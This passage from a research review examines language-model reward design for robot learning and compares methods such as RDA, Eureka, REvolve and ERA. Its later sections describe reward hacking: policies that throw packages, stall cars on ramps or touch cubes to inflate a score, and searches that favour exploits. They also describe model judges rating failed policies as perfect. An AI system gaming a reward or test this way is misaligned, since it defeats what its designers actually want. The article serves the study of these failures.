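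GPT-5 concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the subtask to require both palms on the box throughout the push, then changed the reward. In simplified form, the main change was:

```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
reward_forward = (1 - exp(-max(forward_speed, 0))) * both_hands
reward_progress = exp(-distance_to_goal) * both_hands
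```

This is gating, with a gate that can be partly open. Each contact score lies between 0 and 1, and the gate is the smaller of the two, so one well-placed hand isn't enough. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0.1, the gate is 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.45. When the box moves at 0.4 metres per second, the forward term is then 0.03, compared with 0.26 if both hands score 0.8.

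However, the contact scores depend mainly on each hand's distance from the centre of the box's rear face and don't measure touch, so a hand hovering just behind the box would score about as well as one pressing on it. A humanoid could still push with its torso and collect much of the reward by holding its hands nearby.

### RDA's results

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, with three seeds per task. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, they used GPT-4.1 to rate videos of each policy from 1 to 5 on how well its behaviour followed the instruction, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

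| Benchmark and measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, but its summary figure gives 0.16 and 0.05. The table uses the figure's values because they match the averages of the individual task results in the appendix.

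On ManiSkill, RDA's lead in success depends on one task, plugging in a charger, where it succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. Across the other 11 tasks, Eureka averaged 95% and RDA 92%. On HumanoidBench, the package task shows the clearest benefit from watching the policy. RDA's policies soon succeeded every time, but their alignment rose more gradually, from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds. Eureka's alignment was 0.28.

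To find out what visual feedback contributed, Lee and colleagues added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results on the charger and package tasks.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Analysing the rollouts produced most of the improvement. The analysis includes the values of the reward terms at individual steps as well as the images, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of the images.

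The value of subtasks is less clear. According to the appendix, full RDA had a success rate of 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package, which averages to 0.84, not 1.00. If 0.84 is correct, splitting the instruction into subtasks added almost nothing to the 0.83 from rollout analysis.

### Can a model's rating show that a model's judgement helped?

RDA selects rewards based on a vision-language model's judgements, and a different vision-language model produces the alignment ratings. If both models make the same mistakes, RDA could raise its alignment rating without improving behaviour. To reduce this risk, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings, but both models come from OpenAI and may still make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with GPT-4.1's.

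The basketball task, in which a humanoid must catch a ball and throw it into the basket, gives a reason for caution about the alignment ratings. RDA's policies had a success rate of zero, yet GPT-4.1 gave them a perfect rating, which the scale reserves for videos in which the policy achieves every goal. Eureka's policies succeeded 33% of the time and were rated 0.50. If RDA's basketball rating were zero, its HumanoidBench average would drop from 0.70 to 0.45, just below Eureka's 0.47. Without basketball, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, so RDA still leads on average across the other three tasks.

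The problem is milder in the charger task, where RDA's alignment was also 1.00 although about a third of test episodes failed. The success test requires the charger to be within five millimetres of its final position, which is hard to judge from a video.

Other evidence makes the package result more convincing. The published frames show Eureka's humanoid throwing the package and RDA's humanoid pushing it, and the code change explains why the behaviour would improve.

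RDA also relies partly on a success test. Its prompts include the benchmark's success condition and a request for a large bonus when the policy meets it. That bonus is then among the reward terms GPT-5 is given when it judges a rollout. In the charger example, GPT-5 marked the insertion step as failed partly because the success bonus had stayed at zero. The experiments therefore don't show how well RDA would work on a task where nobody can write such a test.

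### Comparing racing agents in pairs

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) avoided this circularity by checking their results with measurements that the search never used. They wanted an agent that wins races in the game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared their agent with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time.

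In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards. The search trains agents under five of them and compares every pair, which makes ten comparisons. For each pair:

1. The system takes up to three minutes of racing from each agent and cuts it into 15-second clips.
2. GPT-4.1 receives two clips side by side, one from each agent, at ten frames per second. It also receives the game's data for each frame. It describes and compares the driving.
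3. A language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent. It can't call a tie.

The Bradley–Terry model, which R* uses to fit rewards to preferences, turns the ten choices into a ranking. A person then watches the top agent and writes comments for the next round.

The search also uses earlier choices to decide which five of the ten rewards to train, favouring those that would have ranked the recorded agents in the same order as the judge did. In a later test, this filter became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 past choices. A search collects ten choices per round, so the filter probably helped very little.

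For the final evaluation, the researchers measured how long each agent spent touching other cars or off the track. An agent counted as valid if it did no worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran ten searches with each version of the system.

| Version | Valid agents | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
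| Full system, with a model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's preferences seem useful for choosing between agents, since the full system did better than the version with one reward per round. But the full system also had five times as many training runs. Human comments made a larger difference. Without them, agents often broke the limits on collisions and leaving the track, even though the same kind of judge still chose the winners. One of the researchers wrote the comments, so another person's might not have worked as well.

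As a direct test of the judge, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from ten of the search rounds, watching only the videos.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.5% |
| Model with people, using video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with people, using game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with people, using video only | 63.0% |

With all its inputs, the model agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Most of the model's ability came from the game data, and adding video raised agreement by less than three percentage points. A designer who uses a vision-language judge should therefore also give it measurements such as speed and contact.

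### What human ratings show

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has the broadest comparison of people, a model judge and benchmark scores. Two raters scored 257 clips of policies trained during the paper's reward searches, judging how fully each policy completed its task, without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's score for the same episode (1 means identical order).

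| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Both raters were authors of the paper, so they knew the tasks better than most people would and knew the purpose of the study. On the 24 clips that both rated, their completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. They agreed less on whether the behaviour looked natural, with a correlation of 0.54 on 17 clips.

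The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have different causes. Assistax simulates care tasks such as scratching a person's arm, where success depends on contact and force. The raters often gave high scores because the robot reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark's score probably measures something that the raters couldn't see.

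On HumanoidBench, the raters scored the policies much lower than the benchmark did. The benchmark's reward gives credit for upright, forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking or crawling, so here the benchmark is more likely to be wrong. The correlation between the ratings and the benchmark scores may also be low because most ratings were near the bottom of the scale, which left few differences to compare. When human ratings and a benchmark disagree, a designer therefore can't assume that the same one is always right.

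The study also tested Claude Opus 5, which rated rollouts for RDA in the paper's method comparison, as a judge. Human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the score was low, medium or high. The model did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on medium ones, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring policies. Some of that error could come from inaccuracies in the benchmark score, but human error did not rise on those policies.

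This is a problem for a search that relies on the judge. In early rounds, the judge only has to distinguish complete failures from partial successes. In later rounds, most candidates may be fairly good, so the judge is least accurate when it has to pick the best one.

### Where model judges fail

A larger test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), asked 13 models whether real robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where parts must make contact and fit together. The models tested included GPT-4o and several small models, so stronger ones may do better.

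A little algebra shows what such errors do to a search. Suppose a judge correctly recognises successes and failures 77% of the time each, and a policy's true success rate is $p$. The judge will report an average success rate of

$$0.77p + 0.23(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54p$$

If a success test is 77% accurate, a perfect policy appears to succeed 77% of the time, and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 66% of the time. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 140 rollouts of each policy, compared with 16 for a perfect test. If the test were 60% accurate, the gap would shrink to four points.

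The formula assumes that errors are random. If a judge consistently mistakes a charger held against the socket for one plugged into it, more rollouts won't help. Combining judges may not help much either. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three best models, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

The direction of the errors also varies. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. But in *OSCAR* (2026), a judge that matched human labels on 78 of 100 real-robot clips more often mistook success for failure. It rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. A designer would have to check a judge against human labels on the same task before correcting for its bias.

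RDA bases its revisions on an explanation of what went wrong, which is harder to produce than a yes or no. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four models classified the outcomes of robot rollouts, including the type of failure. None exceeded about 63% accuracy with any of the three policies tested. When the gripper had touched nothing, models often reported that it had made contact and tried to grasp an object, some of them more than half the time. In a reward search, that mistake could lead the language model to revise the grasping term when the robot had never reached the object.

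A judge inside the loop can also fail in a way the loop can't detect. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied robot policies that repeatedly retrain and use a judge to decide whether to keep each new version. The loop's classifier reached the same decision as a success test in 35 of 38 rounds. But after one update that included no failures, it accepted all 36 failed attempts in the next round, while every other judge rejected them. A small vision-language model in the same role was more cautious and kept three of 15 new policies. An outside judge rejected none of those three, but it had confirmed two of the discarded policies as improvements.

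## Which design choices help in controlled comparisons

These methods are hard to rank from their own papers because each paper uses a different language model, simulator and training budget. For example, Gao and colleagues found RF-Agent well ahead of Eureka, but when Liu and colleagues reran both with a newer model on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks, Eureka had the higher mean on 11. RF-Agent had the higher average on the seven simpler tasks only because of the cabinet task. Without that task, Eureka averages 1.64 and RF-Agent 1.49.

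### A common test for the methods

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a framework that expresses 14 published methods as versions of one loop. Each method is a configuration file in which each entry sets one design choice, such as the number of rewards per round or the feedback that goes into the prompt. Methods that share a choice also share its code. For example, Eureka and RDA both keep the highest-scoring reward, so BIRD uses the same code to rank their candidates and break ties, although the scores come from different sources.

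The main comparison covers six methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. Of the 21 tasks, ten are for a robot arm (Meta-World), five are for simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo), four are care tasks (Assistax) and two are for a humanoid (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 writes every reward. Most searches have five rounds of eight candidates, so each search trains 40 policies. CARD generates one reward at a time and trains only four policies. It ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

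Within each benchmark, every method uses the same learning algorithm. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, this is PPO with default settings, chosen because a stronger algorithm would solve several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards.

The shared budget changes some of the methods. REvolve normally trains 112 policies in 13 sub-populations, but here it trains 40 in three. RF-Agent gets 40 candidates, half as many as Gao and colleagues gave it on their simpler tasks, so it builds a smaller tree. The results therefore apply to small searches, and a method built for long ones might do better with more candidates. The choice of tasks also affects CARD, which needs a success flag to test new rewards against old recordings. Only Meta-World provides one, so on MuJoCo every reward passes.

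Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* also select candidates using performance measures that RDA lacks. On Meta-World, they rank policies by the same success test that decides the final results, and on the other benchmarks, by their score under the hand-written reference reward. The language model has no access to that reward's code, but the reward still affects which candidates are kept. RDA has to rely on Claude's ratings of images from each rollout.

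### How the methods ranked

REvolve was the strongest published method, leading on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the others consistently beat another by a clear margin. RDA's results were uneven on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because contact forces and speed can't be measured from the few images its judge receives.

CARD did worse than the other methods, but by less than expected given its small search budget. A designer limited to a handful of training runs may therefore lose less performance than expected by using a very small search.

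REvolve's lead over Eureka matches the result reported in *REvolve*. RF-Agent's ordinary result is harder to reconcile with its own paper, and the language model may be part of the reason. When Gao and colleagues switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, Eureka's score on one robot-hand task rose from 13.9 to 22.6, while RF-Agent's rose only from 22.5 to 24.0. On two other tasks, Eureka caught up with RF-Agent. A capable model may write good rewards without much help from the search, and Claude Opus 5 is far more capable than either of those models. The smaller budget and different simulators could also have contributed.

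The ranking doesn't show why REvolve won, because the methods differ in many ways. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, but it also gives the model a Python outline of the environment, while most of the others give it the full source code.

### Thirty design choices, four clear gains

To separate the effects of 30 design choices, the same study added them one at a time to Eureka, RDA and CARD. It used nine tasks, six from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo, and ran five searches for each combination of task and setting. To compare effects across tasks, it divided each change in task score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods' scores. If the standard deviation on a task is 0.2, for example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is an effect of 0.5.

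Only four choices clearly helped.

The clearest gain came from evaluating the best saved version of each policy instead of the last one. BIRD pauses training at up to 20 points to test the policy. With this choice on, it keeps the version that earned the most under the candidate's own reward. Policies sometimes get worse late in training, so the last version can make a good reward look bad. Selecting a version this way needs no task score, so it also works for tasks without one. It could backfire if the agent finds a flaw in the reward late in training, because the version that exploits the flaw would then earn the most.

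Summarising the feedback also helped, possibly because the model can find the main problem more easily in a short summary than in a long list of measurements.

A third gain came from ranking rewards by task success. This is expected, since the search then selects for something very close to what the experiment measures. Designers can only rank rewards this way if they have a success test.

Finally, including the last four turns of the search in the prompt helped. These turns show which edits the model has already tried and how they turned out. Adding the dialogue history in a separate setting had no clear effect, so the form or amount of history may matter.

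Chance could account for one of the four. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one in 40 of the 95% intervals would still lie entirely above zero, which is an average of 0.75 intervals out of 30. The intervals are also fairly rough because they are based on nine tasks.

Several design choices that earlier papers had stressed showed no clear benefit. They include adding the environment's source code to the prompt, reporting each reward term separately, keeping 16 surviving rewards, and splitting the search into two sub-populations. These choices may still have had small effects that nine tasks were too few to detect.

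The result for feedback on separate reward terms seems to conflict with the drop that Ma and colleagues measured when they removed this feedback from Eureka. That drop was largest for robots with many joints, while the nine tasks here involve one arm and three simple bodies. A newer model may also be better at identifying the faulty term from the code.

The test of a larger population limited how much it could help. With 16 survivors and only eight candidates per round, every reward from the first two rounds was kept, so selection couldn't begin until the third of five rounds. Still, neither the larger population nor the sub-populations clearly improved the other methods, so REvolve's success remains unexplained. Its parts may work well only in combination, which testing one choice at a time would miss.

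### The ERA recipes

The researchers next combined simple choices into new methods, starting from RDA, which uses a vision-language judge to rank rewards. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mostly solved: picking and placing an object, pushing one, inserting a peg, and opening a drawer. To save computation, most configurations used 24 to 30 training runs per search. The table shows some of the results as changes in success rate relative to RDA.

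| Configuration | Change from RDA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas for the model's parallel calls | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.01 |
| Five mechanisms from RF-Agent together | +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.22 |
| Description of the design idea before the code | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| The same, without expert demonstrations | +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.12 |
| Final version (ERA-U) | +0.21 | +0.11 to +0.32 |

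These configurations build on different earlier versions, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effects of single changes. The persona result is a reason for caution about R²E's approach of giving the model different roles. However, R²E also gives the roles different example rewards, and some of the persona searches did not finish.

The demonstrations in the fourth row came from the scripted-expert check described earlier. The gain nearly disappeared without this check, even though it had rejected nothing. The check may have helped because the system also gave the judge and the reward writer the scores that each reward assigned to the expert. The difference could also be noise, since the intervals overlap.

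ERA-U keeps RDA's subtasks, its judge and its habit of starting each policy from the best earlier one. It adds five things:

- The model describes its design idea before writing the code.
- The search evaluates the best saved version of each policy, as described above.
- The judge gives a continuous score, apparently twice, where RDA's judge chooses between 0, 0.5 and 1.
- The judge receives measurements of the simulator's state as well as images.
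- The search keeps its current best reward until another one beats it.

It is unclear how much each addition contributes. The last step alone, from +0.01 to +0.21, added the saved policies, turned off a rule that had stopped some training runs early, and roughly tripled the number of training steps.

ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's signal instead of the judge's score. The researchers did no further tuning for it.

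In the full comparison on 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, based on pairwise comparisons of scores on each task. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. It is less certain that ERA-U is better than REvolve, because the study ranks ERA-U second overall but also describes it as ahead of every supervised method except REvolve. All methods reached the maximum score on one task. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and earlier methods on seven, while ERA-S and ERA-U tied for the highest on one.

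The best of 24 noisy configurations will usually look better than it is, so the gain of 0.21 is probably an overestimate. The wider comparison is better evidence, because ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second when the researchers left out the seven tasks they had used during development.

Part of ERA-S's advantage over REvolve may come from reusing policies. Both methods use the same total number of training steps, but REvolve trains every policy from scratch for one round, while a policy in ERA-S can build on training from all five rounds. Reusing policies was among the 30 choices and did not clearly help by itself. The comparison between ERA-U and RDA avoids this problem because both reuse policies.

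### Better policies without a reward closer to the reference

Searches usually find better policies in later rounds. One possible explanation is that the language model's rewards gradually approach the one a human expert wrote. The researchers tested this with EPIC, the measure of distance between rewards mentioned earlier.

EPIC checks whether two rewards favour the same behaviour, even if they use different numbers. Here the calculation starts with 1,024 single steps from recordings of a competent policy and works out what each reward would pay for them. It then removes any difference that potential-based shaping could explain and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of payments. The distance is

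$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Suppose the reference reward for the cube task pays for height in metres. A candidate that pays for height in centimetres and adds a potential for approaching the cube would be at distance 0.

The study measured this distance for the best reward in each round from Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method. On ten Meta-World tasks, the average distance rose slightly for every method. Of the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly rose in ten and clearly fell in one. On four MuJoCo tasks, the rewards from Eureka and RDA also moved further from the reference, by 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. CARD's rewards moved 0.10 closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards were almost as far from the reference as random ones.

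So the policies improved without the rewards becoming more like the reference. This makes sense if many different rewards can teach the same task. The improvement may also have come from parts of the reward that this test hardly covers. An untrained arm spends most of its time far from the cube, in situations that rarely appear in recordings of a competent policy. A revision that helps the arm get started could therefore make training much easier while barely changing the reward's measured distance from the reference.

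### Revising rewards or sampling more of them

Picking the best of many rewards improves results even without feedback, but two studies got better results from search than from simply sampling more rewards. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32, and called their evolutionary search indispensable. Jaswal and colleagues found that LIMEN's search did far better than 30 independent samples.

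BIRD found more mixed results. It ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks, keeping the total number of candidates fixed while varying the number of rounds. With 16 candidates, the options ranged from one round of 16, which uses no feedback, to 16 rounds of one. The number of rounds made no clear difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object), a single round did worst and more rounds did better.

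With 80 candidates in total, splitting them into several rounds showed no clear advantage. A single round of 80 did about as well as ten rounds of eight, and better than Eureka's original five rounds of 16 by 0.01 on average. On three of the harder tasks, the single round's lead over five rounds was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.10. Making the rounds progressively smaller or larger also made little difference. These figures use the best score that any candidate reached at any point in training, so a high figure can reflect a lucky run as well as a good reward function.

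A simple calculation shows how revision could matter in some searches but not others. The table gives the chance that at least one reward is good enough if the model writes each one independently.

| Chance that one reward is good | At least one in 16 | At least one in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 56% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.7% |

In the first row, a single small round is enough, so feedback adds nothing. In the second, revision can help a small search, but a larger sample would work as well. In the third, sampling will probably fail at either size, and the search needs a way to build on partial progress. Anything that moves a task from one row to another could explain why the studies disagree.

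Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation, because BIRD varied it while keeping the language model and search method the same. More rounds helped on only three tasks, all among the four that the published methods had not mostly solved. Results on the fourth, pushing an object, leaned the other way, but the difference could be due to chance. The ERA-U experiments also support this explanation. On those four tasks, a version with 24 candidates in only two rounds scored 0.13 below RDA. The version it was based on also had 24 candidates but used more rounds, and it scored 0.13 above RDA. Each result comes from three searches per task. Ma and colleagues worked largely with robot hands, which are harder to control than the Meta-World arm, so their finding fits too.

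Stronger language models should also reduce the need for revision, since their first attempts are better. GPT-4 wrote Eureka's rewards in 2023, while BIRD used Claude Opus 5. But LIMEN used Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a recent model, and still gained a great deal from revision. A proper test of this explanation would repeat BIRD's experiment with an older model.

LIMEN also has a harder search problem, because it writes both the observation and the reward, and both have to work. If 20% of observations and 20% of rewards were good, and the two were independent, only 4% of pairs would be good. This could explain why revision mattered so much for LIMEN, but it can't explain Eureka's result, since Eureka and BIRD search the same kind of reward code.

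*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes a similar argument outside reward design. It compared elaborate systems for evolving programs with two simple methods. One draws programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully and has it write new ones. With the same budget, at least one simple method matched or beat the elaborate system in every setting. Because the second method also uses earlier attempts, this is stronger evidence against complicated search procedures than against feedback. The paper also found that changing what the programs could express mattered more than changing how the search worked. If the same is true of rewards, a designer might gain more by adding a useful state variable than by switching from Eureka to a tree search.

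For a new task, it seems reasonable to start with one batch of reward functions and revise only if none works well. This adds no work, since any search needs a first batch.

### What BIRD did not test

All of BIRD's tasks involve controlling simulated robots or other simple bodies. Rewards for text or games may behave differently, especially when training takes so little computation that a designer can try thousands of candidates.

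BIRD also used a single model to write every reward, although the choice of model can matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of the full system's. Removing the pool of terms, the reflection steps or the weight calculation lowered performance less. A design choice that makes no difference with Claude Opus 5 could still help a smaller or cheaper model.

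Finally, the comparison provides little evidence about how to choose state variables. It left out LIMEN, although BIRD can run it, and BIRD has no version of the state execution table or the causal graph described earlier. If all six methods tend to overlook the same useful variable, readers could not tell that from the ranking.

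## Misspecification and reward hacking

The comparisons so far rank methods by benchmark score, which helps a designer only if high-scoring policies do what the designer wants. Reward hacking is when a policy earns a high reward or a high score but fails to do what the designer intended. The usual cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the behavior the reward encourages and the behavior the designer wants.

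### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

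where $J$ is a policy's expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy's return and lowers the true one.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives reward only for a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

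The second policy earns a higher proxy reward, although it leaves the house dirtier. If the proxy rewarded cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies would exist, because the one room left out of the proxy is never worth more than a room it includes.

An agent trained on a hackable proxy reward will not necessarily hack it. A robot that cleans all three rooms also earns the attic proxy's maximum of 1, and training might well find that policy.

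The definition becomes much stricter if policies can act at random. With the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.5 on both, so this proxy is hackable too. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless two rewards favour exactly the same changes in those frequencies, some change raises one return and lowers the other.

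Practically every reward a person or model writes is therefore hackable in this sense. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy lifts the cube half the time and the proxy's best policy only touches it, the proxy is hackable.

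### Three kinds of misspecification

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds, each of which roughly matches a step in writing a reward. It illustrates them with a traffic system that should keep commutes short and driving smooth.

| Kind | Traffic example | Where it tends to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalising acceleration too little | Combining the terms |
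| Wrong variable | Rewarding average speed instead of short commutes | Choosing state variables |
| Restricted scope | Measuring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Describing the task |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" trained agents on nine faulty rewards built for the study, in traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Five lowered the true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong variable, and the only one with restricted scope. Nine cases are too few to establish rates, but they give a designer some reason to check what each term measures before adjusting its weight.

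More capable agents often did worse. In one traffic task, a controlled car had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small policy networks merged the car, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. In four of the five harmful cases, the change in behavior was sudden, so results from smaller networks gave little warning.

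Model-written rewards fail in all three ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) audits rewards for grid puzzles and identifies two common failures. In one, which the paper calls reward flooding, shaping rewards pile up without the agent completing the task. The main problem there is wrong weights, as it is for the arm that earns more by touching the cube than by lifting it.

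Lee and colleagues' prompt for their version of Eureka includes two precautions: a large one-time reward for success and a range of 0 to 1 for every term before weighting. These help, but a term that averages 0.5 still adds 500 over a 1,000-step episode, so the success reward has to be very large to outweigh it.

Some reward functions use the wrong variable. For example, the "contact" scores in GPT-5's package-pushing reward mainly measure each hand's distance from the box. This kind of error can come from the model's own choice or from the description it was given, which may not list contact forces. The other common failure that Wang and colleagues found, misunderstanding the environment's interface, can also come from either source.

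*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of restricted scope. GPT-4 wrote rewards for a four-legged robot that was meant to run forward at 2 metres per second. One version of the prompt gave only the task and the simulator's code. The resulting policy ran at 1.83 metres per second in simulation, dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward covered speed and smoothness in the simulator, and the prompt did not include any requirement that the policy work outside it.

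Human designers have the same difficulty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the agent later meets others. It proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original situations, and having the agent avoid risks in new ones.

### When the policy exploits the reward

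Reward hacking can happen at two levels. At the first, the policy exploits the reward function. For example, a robot arm rewarded for touching a cube might touch it for the whole episode, earning a high return but a task score of zero. A search with a sound task score will drop that reward, but only after a wasted training run.

Wang and colleagues detect this pattern automatically. After a short training run, their system flags a reward if the average return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The language model then revises the reward using the old code, the results and the warning. On one puzzle, in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the success rate rose from 31.2% with the first reward to 86.7% after up to three revisions.

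It is unclear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis. When the first prompt included the full interface description and a list of typical failures, success without revision was much closer to success with revision. Across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six differences between the two approaches was significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing four rewards and keeping the best one was also competitive.

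The warning also produces false alarms. In a short training run, an arm that has learned to reach the cube but not yet to lift it looks the same as an arm that will never lift it, because both have a high return and no success.

An unchecked model-written reward can be worse than no shaping at all. In a puzzle where the agent must get past lava, Claude Haiku 4.5's first rewards gave an average success rate of 38.2%, compared with 64.4% when the agent received only the sparse reward. A hand-written shaped reward gave 63.1%, so shaping had little room to improve results on this puzzle.

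### When the search exploits the task score

At the second level, the policy does well on the task score itself but doesn't do what the designer intended. For example, Eureka's humanoid that throws the package passes the benchmark's success test, so the search keeps the faulty reward and builds on it. The underlying limitation, as Cardenoso and Caarls describe it, is that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but can't define good performance for itself.

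Searching over more candidate rewards makes this problem worse, because each one is another chance to find a flaw in the score. Suppose 5% of rewards train a good policy that scores 0.9, 1% train a policy that exploits the score and gets 1.0, and the rest train policies that score lower. The search returns the policy with the highest score, so it returns an exploit whenever the candidates include one.

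| Candidates | Chance of returning a good policy | Chance of returning an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 48% | 15% |
| 80 | 44% | 55% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |

The chance of a good result peaks at 59% with about 35 candidates. After that, another candidate is more likely to replace a good policy with an exploit than to produce the first good policy. Revision can speed up the shift toward exploits, because the code that produced an exploit goes into the next prompt as the best example so far.

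The calculation assumes that a policy scores higher by exploiting the metric than by doing the task properly. If good policies could also reach 1.0, the search might keep one. The search collects lucky scores the same way it collects exploits. Retraining with new seeds exposes a lucky score, but an exploit will usually score well again.

DrEureka shows how a score can rank the worse policy higher. Its task score for running sums $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the episode, where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second. The policy that dragged its hip ran at 1.83, which scores 0.89 per step if the speed is steady. Another policy, trained with a reward from a prompt that included safety instructions, ran at 1.70 in simulation, which scores 0.70. This second policy could run on the real robot, but a search choosing between the two by this score would have kept the first, which fell over.

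Ma and colleagues explain that a robot in a simulator can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so selecting reward functions by that score favours those without safety terms.

### Hopping, rocking and pressing too hard

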